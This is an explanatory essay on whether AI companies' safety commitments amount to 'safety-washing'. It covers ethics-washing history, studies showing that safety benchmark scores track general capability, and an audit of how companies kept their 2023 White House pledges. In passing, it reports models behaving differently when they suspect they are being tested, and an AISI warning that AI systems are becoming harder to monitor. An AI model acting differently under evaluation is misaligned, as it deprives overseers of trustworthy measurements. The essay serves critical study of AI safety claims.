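# Safety-washing: are AI companies' safety commitments reputational cover?

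## What does it mean to accuse an AI company of safety-washing?

Safety-washing means gaining credit for AI safety through claims or promises that one's actions don't match. Critics mostly apply the term to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples.

Many of these companies' safety promises are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), for instance, companies promised to publish a report, including safety evaluations, with each significant new model. Several companies also have a safety framework, a published set of rules for testing their models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible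 Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a larger group of companies promised to write such frameworks. The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* explains that, under this promise, a company may have to halt development of a model if it cannot reduce the model's risks.

### From greenwashing to ethics-washing

The term "safety-washing" comes from "greenwashing", which the biologist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986. He had noticed hotels asking guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, while the hotels saved money on laundry. Greenwashing now has many definitions, but Koch and Denner (2025) find that researchers share the general idea of a gap between what an organisation says about the environment and how it acts.

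Ethics-washing applies the idea to technology. It is the charge that companies adopt ethics principles and ethics boards to look responsible or head off regulation. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, took the term from a talk the legal scholar Chris Marsden gave that May. Wagner argued that governments that could not or would not legislate had come to treat ethics as the easy option, a new name for industry self-regulation. One of his examples is a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved, but blamed the British government for the transfer of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis.

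Wagner set out six minimum conditions for taking an ethics commitment seriously. The organisation should involve the people affected early and regularly, submit to independent outside oversight, and explain how it reaches decisions. It should keep a stable list of standards and justify choosing them. It must not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

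The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge as a member of the 52-person expert group that wrote the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI, attacking the guidelines in an op-ed as soon as they came out in April 2019. In the extracts that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre published under the title *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger calls the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague, but also the best in the world on the subject. Metzinger also writes that industry cultivates ethical debates to buy time and delay regulation. Häggström (2019), who had worked with Metzinger on draft text that the group did not adopt, quotes that passage with approval in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*.

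Metzinger's main evidence was the removal of the "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out altogether. Ursula Pachl, a consumer advocate in the group, gave a similar account in AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, saying that the head of Digitaleurope, a lobby association whose members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, had the term removed from the document. The lobbyist declined to comment to AlgorithmWatch, but welcomed the result as a breakthrough by a diverse group in Digitaleurope's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), a statement issued the day the guidelines were published. The two participants' accounts are decent evidence that industry weakened the text, but they give less support to the claim that industry joined the exercise to stall legislation.

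Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019) reports an exchange about whether a company's motives matter. Facebook had given the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million for an AI ethics centre, and Metzinger said that nobody believed the gift was sincere. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, answered that the outcome is what counts, even if one questions a company's motives.

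### Safety-washing and its two forms

Scholl (2022) proposed the term "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post of the same name on LessWrong, a forum with a long interest in AI risk. A reader replied that people in AI ethics were already using it in 2018. Scholl's model for the practice was Chevron, which by one account spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions advertising it. The AI example was a start-up that trained models to operate other software and described this as the safest path to general intelligence. Scholl suspected that the work did more harm than good to safety, but admitted to knowing the company only from its website.

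A few months later a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware safety-washing*, gave a fuller account. A company might set up a safety team, show it to journalists and give it little power. It might choose whichever idea of safety costs it least. The post names four harms that follow:

- Confusion. The word "safety" loses its meaning, and people lose sight of what matters, much as someone worried about the climate may concentrate on towels.
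- Accidental harm. People work for or invest in a company that they would have avoided had they known what it does.
- False security. The public believes that someone has the problem in hand, and prepares less for it.
- Weaker incentives. A company that already enjoys the credit has less reason to pay for the real thing.

The post argues for these harms by analogy and offers no measurements from AI. A commenter also pointed out that the analogy is imperfect, because anyone can count a factory's emissions but experts disagree about what makes an AI system safe. The commenter's concern was that people could use the word "safety-washing" to attack anyone who favours a different approach.

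The early examples contain two separate accusations. The first is about measurement. Scholl's start-up presented a gain in capability as a gain in safety, and this charge depends on whether what a company or researcher measures, such as a score on a safety benchmark (a fixed test for comparing AI models), tracks anything beyond general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave the charge a statistical basis. Researchers can be guilty of it while being completely sincere, because they trusted a bad test. The second accusation, which the safety team without power illustrates, is that a company makes public promises too vague to check, breaks its promises, or withdraws them after being praised for them. Settling it requires a dated record of what the company promised and a record of what it then did.

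### Four questions for the accuser

*How can we know if you are serious?* (2025), a paper in the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*, reviews existing definitions of ethics-washing and finds a common pattern, in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics that its behaviour or intentions do not match. The paper's test is behaviour, because outsiders can observe it without knowing what anyone intended. One of its cases is the AI ethics council that Google announced in March 2019 and dissolved nine days later. The council's unpaid members were to meet four times a year and give advice that Google's engineers could ignore.

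Safety-washing, defined by conduct, likewise requires no proof of bad faith. A fair accuser still has to keep the question of bad faith apart from the rest, and so has four things to establish:

1. What did the company claim, in what words and on what date?
2. What did it do?
3. What credit did the claim earn, whether praise, customers, recruits or gentler treatment by lawmakers?
4. Did the company know of the gap between claim and conduct?

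Alder, an invented company, promises in January that outside experts will test each of its models for dangerous biological knowledge before release. Newspapers praise the promise, and a senator cites it as a reason to postpone a bill. In September Alder releases a new model. Four different histories could have led to that release.

| | Claim | Conduct | Credit | Did Alder know of a gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
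| Broken promise | The January promise still stands | No outside test | Undeserved | Unclear: muddle and bad faith leave the same record |
| Revised promise | In June Alder publicly switched to in-house tests | In-house test | Deserved for the new promise only; the senator may still have the old one in mind | It knew of the change and announced it |
| Kept but undisclosed | The January promise still stands | Outside test, no publication | Deserved, though nobody outside can confirm it | There was no gap |
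| Deception | In September Alder adds that the experts have tested the model | No outside test | Undeserved, and greater than before | Yes |

From outside, the broken promise and the undisclosed one look identical: a new model and no report. A critic who searches and finds nothing may say that Alder has not shown that it kept its word, which is a weaker statement than that Alder broke it. (Had Alder promised to publish the results as well, silence alone would settle the matter.)

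Revising a commitment is the most disputed case. Anthropic describes its framework as designed to evolve, and a rule written before anyone understood a risk may well deserve rewriting. The change becomes safety-washing when the company keeps getting credit for the old wording, for instance because it made the change quietly. An accuser who alleges deception has to answer the fourth question, which usually requires internal documents or testimony.

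### A precedent from the chemical industry

Outsiders can sometimes test such a charge with data, as a study of American chemical firms showed. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes that every member had to adopt. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no emissions levels. Firms graded their own progress, and no outsider had to check their grades. The association, whose approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", had never expelled a member for falling short.

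King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compare two predictions about firms that join a self-regulation program. If peer pressure, new norms and shared know-how were enough without sanctions, members should have cleaned up faster than other firms. If membership made good and bad firms look alike, members should have improved more slowly.

The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, to which American plants must by law report their emissions. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996; 130 of the firms were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a plant's total was

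E = Σ (w × e),

where e is the pounds released of a given chemical and w its toxicity weight. The weight is the inverse of the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. For arsenic that is one pound and for isopropyl alcohol 5,000, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much. They then estimated what a plant of the same size in the same line of business would release in that year, and scored each plant on the difference between the actual and the expected figure. Averaging over a firm's plants gave a score for the firm, and the yearly change in that score showed whether the firm was gaining on its peers or falling behind.

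Firms that polluted more than was typical for their sector were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. Members then improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter model that controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made its members worse, but they were more confident that it had not made them improve faster.

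Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry over the decade. A member of Responsible Care could have honestly advertised large cuts, and only the comparison with non-members showed that the program had not visibly contributed to them.

King and Lenox state most of their study's limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms and so looked dirtier than they were. Emissions are also only part of what the codes covered. Of the four questions, King and Lenox had good evidence on two, the claim and the conduct. They assumed an answer to the third, that membership brought credit, and left open the fourth, whether the failure came from deception or naivety.

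King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear power industry's self-regulation, which worked well according to one detailed account. A government regulator backed the nuclear scheme and could punish offenders. King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" control sanctions, meaning people who are independent enough to judge fairly and have the data they need to judge. The chemical industry moved some way in that direction. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), its representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the study with helping the programme to improve.

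### The case for voluntary promises

The main defence of a voluntary promise is that it sets a public standard and makes backing out harder. Once a company has written down the tests it will run, its staff, customers and critics can quote the text back at it, which they cannot do to a company that promised nothing. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* adds that tying further development to protective measures makes those measures urgent within the company, and makes a pause more likely if they are not ready in time. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points to aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and the government later built its regulations on them.

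The aviation example supports voluntary commitments as a step toward law, but offers little support for commitments that stay voluntary. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* concedes that some companies will not sign such commitments, that oversight will be limited, and that the public should demand more safety than developers will provide voluntarily. The Center for AI Safety considers safety frameworks useful, but objects that companies can violate them without serious consequences and that they do not merit most of the safety movement's political effort.

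The defence also assumes that people read the promises. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a generally approving response to the 2024 pledges, complains that people pay almost no attention to what the frameworks contain or whether companies follow them. Companies get credit for having a plan. When so few people check, a company loses very little by backing out, and the smoke screen that King and Lenox described becomes easy to maintain.

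Critics can also err in the opposite direction, by treating all ethics as a façade. Bietti's *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) accepts that ethics-washing by technology companies is on the rise, but warns that condemning it has made this dismissal a habit. People with the habit confuse moral philosophy with the boards and codes that companies set up in its name, and so lose a means of judging those boards and codes. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) comes close to this. It calls the idea that technology capitalists have a legitimate interest in ethics ridiculous, and holds that the ethicists they hire typically rubber-stamp the latest project. That may be true in many cases, but a critic who assumes it in advance has no reason to check any particular promise, and will treat a company that keeps its word the same as one that doesn't.

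## Does a better score on a safety benchmark show that a model is safer?

The first form of the charge is that companies present gains in general capability as gains in safety. A company might release a larger model that scores ten points higher than its predecessor on a truthfulness test, and announce that the new model is safer. If larger models nearly always score higher on that test, even when their makers did no safety work, the gain is weak evidence that the company did any. Ren and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, investigated which safety benchmarks have this problem.

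### How the study measures the overlap

The study covers 26 chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and 27 base models, which have not had that training. Ren and colleagues collected each model's scores on twelve benchmarks of general ability, such as school mathematics, medical exam questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table, B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. A five-point lead may be large on one benchmark and trivial on another, so they rescaled every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

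They then reduced the twelve columns to one number per model. Principal component analysis finds a set of weights, one for each benchmark, that makes the models' weighted totals differ from each other as much as possible. (The squares of the weights must add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) This set of weights is the first principal component, PC₁, and a model's weighted total is its capabilities score:

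Capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ = w₁Bᵢ₁ + w₂Bᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂Bᵢ₁₂

A single number summarizes a model's results on these tests well because a model that does well on one usually does well on the others. This number accounts for 71% of the variation in results among the chat models and 78% among the base models. The scores show only how models compare with one another. Among chat models, they range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

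The last step compares this score with each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that higher always means safer. The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which looks only at the order of the models. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result runs from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Ren and colleagues call it the capabilities correlation.

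Suppose five models are ranked 1 to 5 on ability, and a safety test ranks them 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. The squared differences in rank add up to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. If another test ranks them 3, 1, 5, 2, 4, the squared differences add up to 14, and ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Knowing the ability ranking would let someone predict the first test's ranking almost exactly, but would be little help in predicting the second's.

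Ren and colleagues use correlations between ability tests to judge what counts as a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams built to measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82. Their own ability benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark that correlates with general ability in that range is therefore about as close to general ability as one ability test is to another. They treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

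### Which benchmarks follow ability

About half of the safety benchmarks had high correlations. The table gives the main results, rounded to two decimals.

| Area | Benchmark and what it tests | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference alignment | MT-Bench: quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Human preference alignment | Chatbot Arena: users' votes between two anonymous models | 0.62 | not given |
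| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA: avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS: recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Static adversarial robustness | ANLI: a fixed set of trick questions | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Bias | BBQ Ambiguous: stereotyping when the facts are unclear | −0.37 | 0.31 |
| Bias | Discrim-Eval: unequal decisions about people | 0.33 | 0.14 |
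| Dynamic adversarial robustness | Human-written jailbreaks: resisting prompts that trick a model into helping with harm | −0.31 | −0.79 |
| Dynamic adversarial robustness | GCG: resisting computer-generated text that does the same | −0.28 | −0.62 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.66 |
| Weapons knowledge | WMDP: lacking knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks | −0.89 | −0.91 |

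A negative figure means more capable models did worse. More capable chat models flattered users more and contained more information that could help an attacker, so a company cannot raise its score on these two tests just by building a bigger model.

Among base models, the capabilities score has a correlation of 0.965 with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Several safety benchmarks are also strongly correlated with compute. Among chat models, the correlation is 0.83 for TruthfulQA and 0.80 for MT-Bench. A developer could expect to improve its score on either benchmark by training with more compute.

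The benchmarks' names did not reliably indicate how closely their scores followed ability. "Adversarial robustness" covers both ANLI, which correlates with ability at 0.82, and jailbreak tests with negative correlations. AdvGLUE adds typos and misleading rewording to an ordinary language test called GLUE. GLUE correlates with ability at 0.62 and AdvGLUE at 0.66, so the added attacks did nothing to separate robustness from ability. Ren and colleagues call this a jangle fallacy, the belief that two things differ because they have different names. They also criticized their own side's work. Dan Hendrycks, who had the idea for the study, led the work on ETHICS, one of the benchmarks that followed ability.

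Even the choice of formula can decide the result. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy; a calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure it with the Brier score, on which lower is better, and which splits into two parts:

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

Accuracy here means the share of right answers at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another is always 95% sure and right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the first part of the Brier score is zero for each. The second part is 0.24 for the weaker model and 0.05 for the stronger one, so the stronger model wrongly appears far better calibrated. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with overall accuracy, while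 a measure built from the first part alone had a correlation of 0.20.

### What follows from a high correlation

Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that a benchmark likely measures capability rather than a distinct safety property. On its own, that reading is too strong. Newer cars tend to be both faster and better in crash tests, but a crash test does not measure speed. Similarly, a model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for people who ask it about medicine, whether the improvement came from a safety team or a larger training run.

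The correlation is much better evidence about whether a company deserves credit for the improvement. If a property improves with scale anyway, a company that has only scaled up its model has no separate safety achievement to claim. The model may also have become less safe in other ways, since the models that did best on TruthfulQA generally knew more about weapons too. Ren and colleagues therefore ask developers to claim a safety improvement only when safety has improved by more than the general advance in ability would explain, which they call differential progress.

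Researchers can show such progress by comparing the same model's scores before and after applying a safety technique. Even a benchmark that closely tracks general ability can be useful for that comparison. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of controlling for ability in this way would last. Early work on how well image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used measures that controlled for general ability, but later work gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks with the control built in, and they ask the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish how strongly scores correlate with capabilities.

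As the study acknowledges, a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero. The low figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, Discrim-Eval's correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.1 to 0.6 by the standard approximation. This range understates the uncertainty because it treats the models as independent, and eight of the 26 belong to one family, Qwen1.5.

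The jailbreak correlations count as low for chat models, but among base models the correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −0.79. This is probably because base models have not been trained to refuse, so a more capable one gives a more competent answer to a harmful request. The study's remark that its findings generally change little between the two groups does not hold for jailbreaks.

Rank correlation also ignores the size of a difference. If five models, ranked from least to most capable, score 90.1, 90.2, 90.3, 90.4 and 90.5, the correlation is a perfect 1, yet no company would advertise a gain of a tenth of a point. A forum reader raised this objection to the study, arguing that the relevant measure for safety-washing is the slope, or how much a score rises as capability rises. Ren and colleagues mention slope in places, noting for instance that scores on MACHIAVELLI, a test of power-seeking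 in text adventure games, hardly differed between models. But their method section doesn't define slope, and their main tables rank benchmarks by correlation alone.

The researchers have also explained that their criticism applies to benchmarks that developers try to score well on, and not to "diagnostic" benchmarks, which measure whether a model has reached some level of dangerous ability. Scores on diagnostic benchmarks are supposed to rise with capability. A company that reports that its new model can now help with a cyberattack is giving a warning, and the warning is better when the test closely tracks real ability.

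### Evidence from newer models

All the models in the main analysis date from 2024 or earlier and have openly available weights. GPT-4o, which the study examined separately, was already clearly ahead of them, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4o. The correlations may have changed since the study. Ren and colleagues suspect that ANLI measured something distinct in earlier models but stopped doing so as models improved.

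Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. The official R-Judge score correlates at 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly identifies as harmless correlates with MMLU at only 0.16. How closely R-Judge results track general knowledge therefore depends on which result one reports, much as with the two measures of calibration.

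The official score can also place a model with some skill below a program that answers "unsafe" every time. The score is an F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The program would catch every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its alarms would be correct because 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

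Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives an agent harmful tasks and measures how much of each it completes. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of the lowest scores for scientific knowledge, ranked as the safest of 18 models. The measure does not count refusals separately, so an agent that tries to do harm and fails scores as safe as one that refuses. A model can therefore score well because it lacks ability, which is the reverse of the error that Ren and colleagues had in mind.

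Wang and colleagues also warn about small samples. Among the first seven models they tested, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws produced a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Their results are not all negative. After they adjusted for general knowledge, AgentHarm scores still correlated at 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which suggests that the benchmark measures something other than knowledge. But the margin of error is wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, and both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation does not show that AgentHarm measures safety in general.

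*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous capabilities, found a similar result. Safety on this test had a correlation of about 0.10 with general capability. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about right and wrong, where scores rise with general capability, and tests of how it tends to behave, where they often don't.

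The later studies support the jangle argument almost by accident. *PropensityBench* measured general capability with Chatbot Arena, and Wang and colleagues measured it partly with GPQA. Both had appeared as safety benchmarks in the 2024 study, Chatbot Arena for alignment and GPQA for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) uses the data and code behind the 2024 results to select nine "safetywashing-proof" benchmarks. Three of them, all jailbreak tests, agreed closely with one another, but many of the others had very low correlations. Evidently, safety benchmarks do not all measure the same thing even after general ability is removed, so a company's model that does well on one may do badly on another. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu et al.,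 2026) offers a checklist for building better benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the paper as a review of 210 safety benchmarks that found recurring gaps between the behaviour tested and the risk claimed.

Another reason to distrust scores is that models now often suspect they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that this suspicion shaped a choice by its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a related warning in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

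### Has any company done it?

The 2024 study shows that a company could safety-wash with benchmarks. The preprint's abstract warns that high correlations could enable safety-washing. In the NeurIPS conference proceedings, the word appears in the title but not in the abstract, which presents the result as advice on where to direct research. That abstract draws on the "Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that methods which exploit growing computing power eventually beat those that don't. On that view, safety researchers should work on the problems that scale won't solve. The statistics directly support this advice, but accusing a company of safety-washing would require a different kind of evidence.

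Ren and colleagues claim that companies often report correlated safety metrics to appear responsible, especially under public or regulatory pressure, but they cite no example. They also describe two routes to the same result that don't involve company publicity: work by a safety team gets the label "safety" by default, and researchers describe capability work as safety work to win grants.

Their closest example to a corporate case is Google DeepMind's use of BBQ, a bias benchmark. BBQ's ambiguous questions don't reveal who did something, and a biased model answers with a stereotype. The disambiguated questions supply the missing fact, which makes them closer to a reading test, and BBQ's makers included them for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the disambiguated questions have a 0.77 correlation with ability. Ren and colleagues fault Google DeepMind for using that part as a "safety"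 metric anyway, and cite the technical report on Gemma, the company's family of open models.

If they are right about the report, Google DeepMind made a safety claim that its evidence did not support. But they call this a mistake, and offer no evidence that the company knew of the problem or that the score won it any customers or goodwill. Gemma's report also came out before their study had measured the correlation. A developer that presents the same score as a safety gain today has less excuse, and so does anyone who grades companies on such scores without checking what they measure. The question of what these scores measure also bears on the AI Safety Index, whose indicators include safety benchmarks.

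## Did companies keep their promises to the White House?

The second form of the charge concerns public promises. The promises companies made to the White House in 2023 are a good test of it, because researchers have since examined them company by company.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. They said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but did not undo the commitments.

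In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies. The table lists the eight commitments and the companies' average score on each.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | To have staff and outside experts attack new models in search of dangerous behaviour | 35% |
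| Information sharing | To share what they learn about risks with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Security of model weights | To protect the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run it | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | To reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Watermarking and provenance | To help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
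| Public reporting | To publish each model's capabilities, limitations, proper uses and safety evaluations | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | To support safety research, trust and safety teams, privacy and child protection | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and to educate workers and the public | 35% |

The commitments never covered every model. The July 2023 text applied to generative models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model. The September wording covers a case the July wording missed, in which a company well behind GPT-4 releases a much better model that is still behind GPT-4. Neither wording covers a small, cheap model that is weaker than the company's best, even if millions of people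 use it.

### How the study reached its scores

The White House text has no test for whether a company has done enough. Wang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 indicators, each a yes-or-no question based on the text's wording. They then read what the companies had published up to 31 December 2024, including blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and safety frameworks, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They left out press reports and leaks. A company earned a point only if its own documents showed that it had met the indicator.

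One indicator covers the promise to empower trust and safety teams. To pass, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Their documents described safety assessments before a model's launch and teams with the power to block malicious users. Anthropic described faster safety work as a key goal of the whole company, but the researchers found nothing about the powers of a trust and safety team. Amazon described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which was also not enough to pass.

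Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 76%, and all four researchers settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive given that about half of the final scores are passes, so two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

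### How the companies did

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of frontier AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The two comparisons largely overlap because six of the seven July signatories belonged to the Forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, which suggests that signing early mattered less than being the kind of company that joins the Forum. Membership also earned points directly, but only on two indicators about information sharing, so it can account for at most 7 points of the 33-point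 gap.

The study gives two averages for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The lower figure fits the text, which says that 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on all three indicators and none got full marks. The other five could then have earned at most two of the three points each, or 10 of the 48 available (21%). The higher figure comes from score tables that give Palantir all three points, although the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero. The overall average rounds to 53% either way.

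Public reporting deserves more attention than the ranking because it is the only commitment that required companies to publish anything, so a lack of published evidence counts against them. The researchers found published safety evaluations for the leading models of only five of the 16 companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They also found results for only five companies from adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Only Anthropic passed all seven indicators under this commitment.

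This is the study's best evidence of broken promises, but it does not prove eleven breaches. The commitments allow companies to withhold results that would be irresponsible to disclose. The researchers may have overlooked a document, since they acknowledge that companies bury or take down important ones. They also scored each company on its flagship model without establishing that the model was powerful enough for the commitments to cover it.

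### What a score leaves open

On the other seven commitments, a zero may mean only that the company said nothing. Anthropic failed the indicator on restricting access to model weights because its safety framework discussed access controls without mentioning weights. This does not show that any employee could copy Claude's weights. A company also has good reason not to describe its defences in full, since doing so would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably have said more without harm.

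A high score can be just as uninformative. Half of the companies, including Anthropic, made no audio or image models and so passed all four watermarking indicators automatically. Without these automatic passes, the average across all companies and indicators drops from 53% to about 50%. All 16 companies passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because all had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers chose to credit helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal.

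A larger problem with using the scores to accuse or clear a company of safety-washing is that they are based on what companies said they did. OpenAI's 83% is the share of indicators for which it had published a satisfactory account. A company with poor practices would score well if it published satisfactory accounts, and press reports of those practices would not lower its score.

The scores also don't show whether the pledge changed anything. Every company passed the indicator on reporting its model's capabilities, but a company that sells a model would advertise its capabilities anyway. Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed, so they couldn't compare them with companies that hadn't, as King and Lenox could for the chemical industry's programme. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the commitments already suited the business of the first group of signatories better than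 that of later ones.

For an MIT Technology Review article on the first anniversary of the commitments, the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less evidence of progress on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting. The later scores broadly match her findings, except on public reporting, which had the second-highest average score, 64%.

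Wang and colleagues rejected some of the companies' claims about themselves. Meta said it had met the commitment on information sharing by publishing material about its models. The researchers counted that as public reporting, and wanted to see Meta share something that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but didn't say that it covered the company's AI systems. These look more like generous readings of vague promises than lies. The researchers were more complimentary about an Anthropic web page that lists each of the company's commitments next to what it has done about them. The page gives critics specific claims to check, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic kept its word.

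### The 2026 accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a new set of promises at the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. President Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports its four "layers of controls and audits":

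1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
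4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and auditors and oversees repairs.

The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI, including the White House's own list in December, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Elon Musk signed as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, are not among the six.

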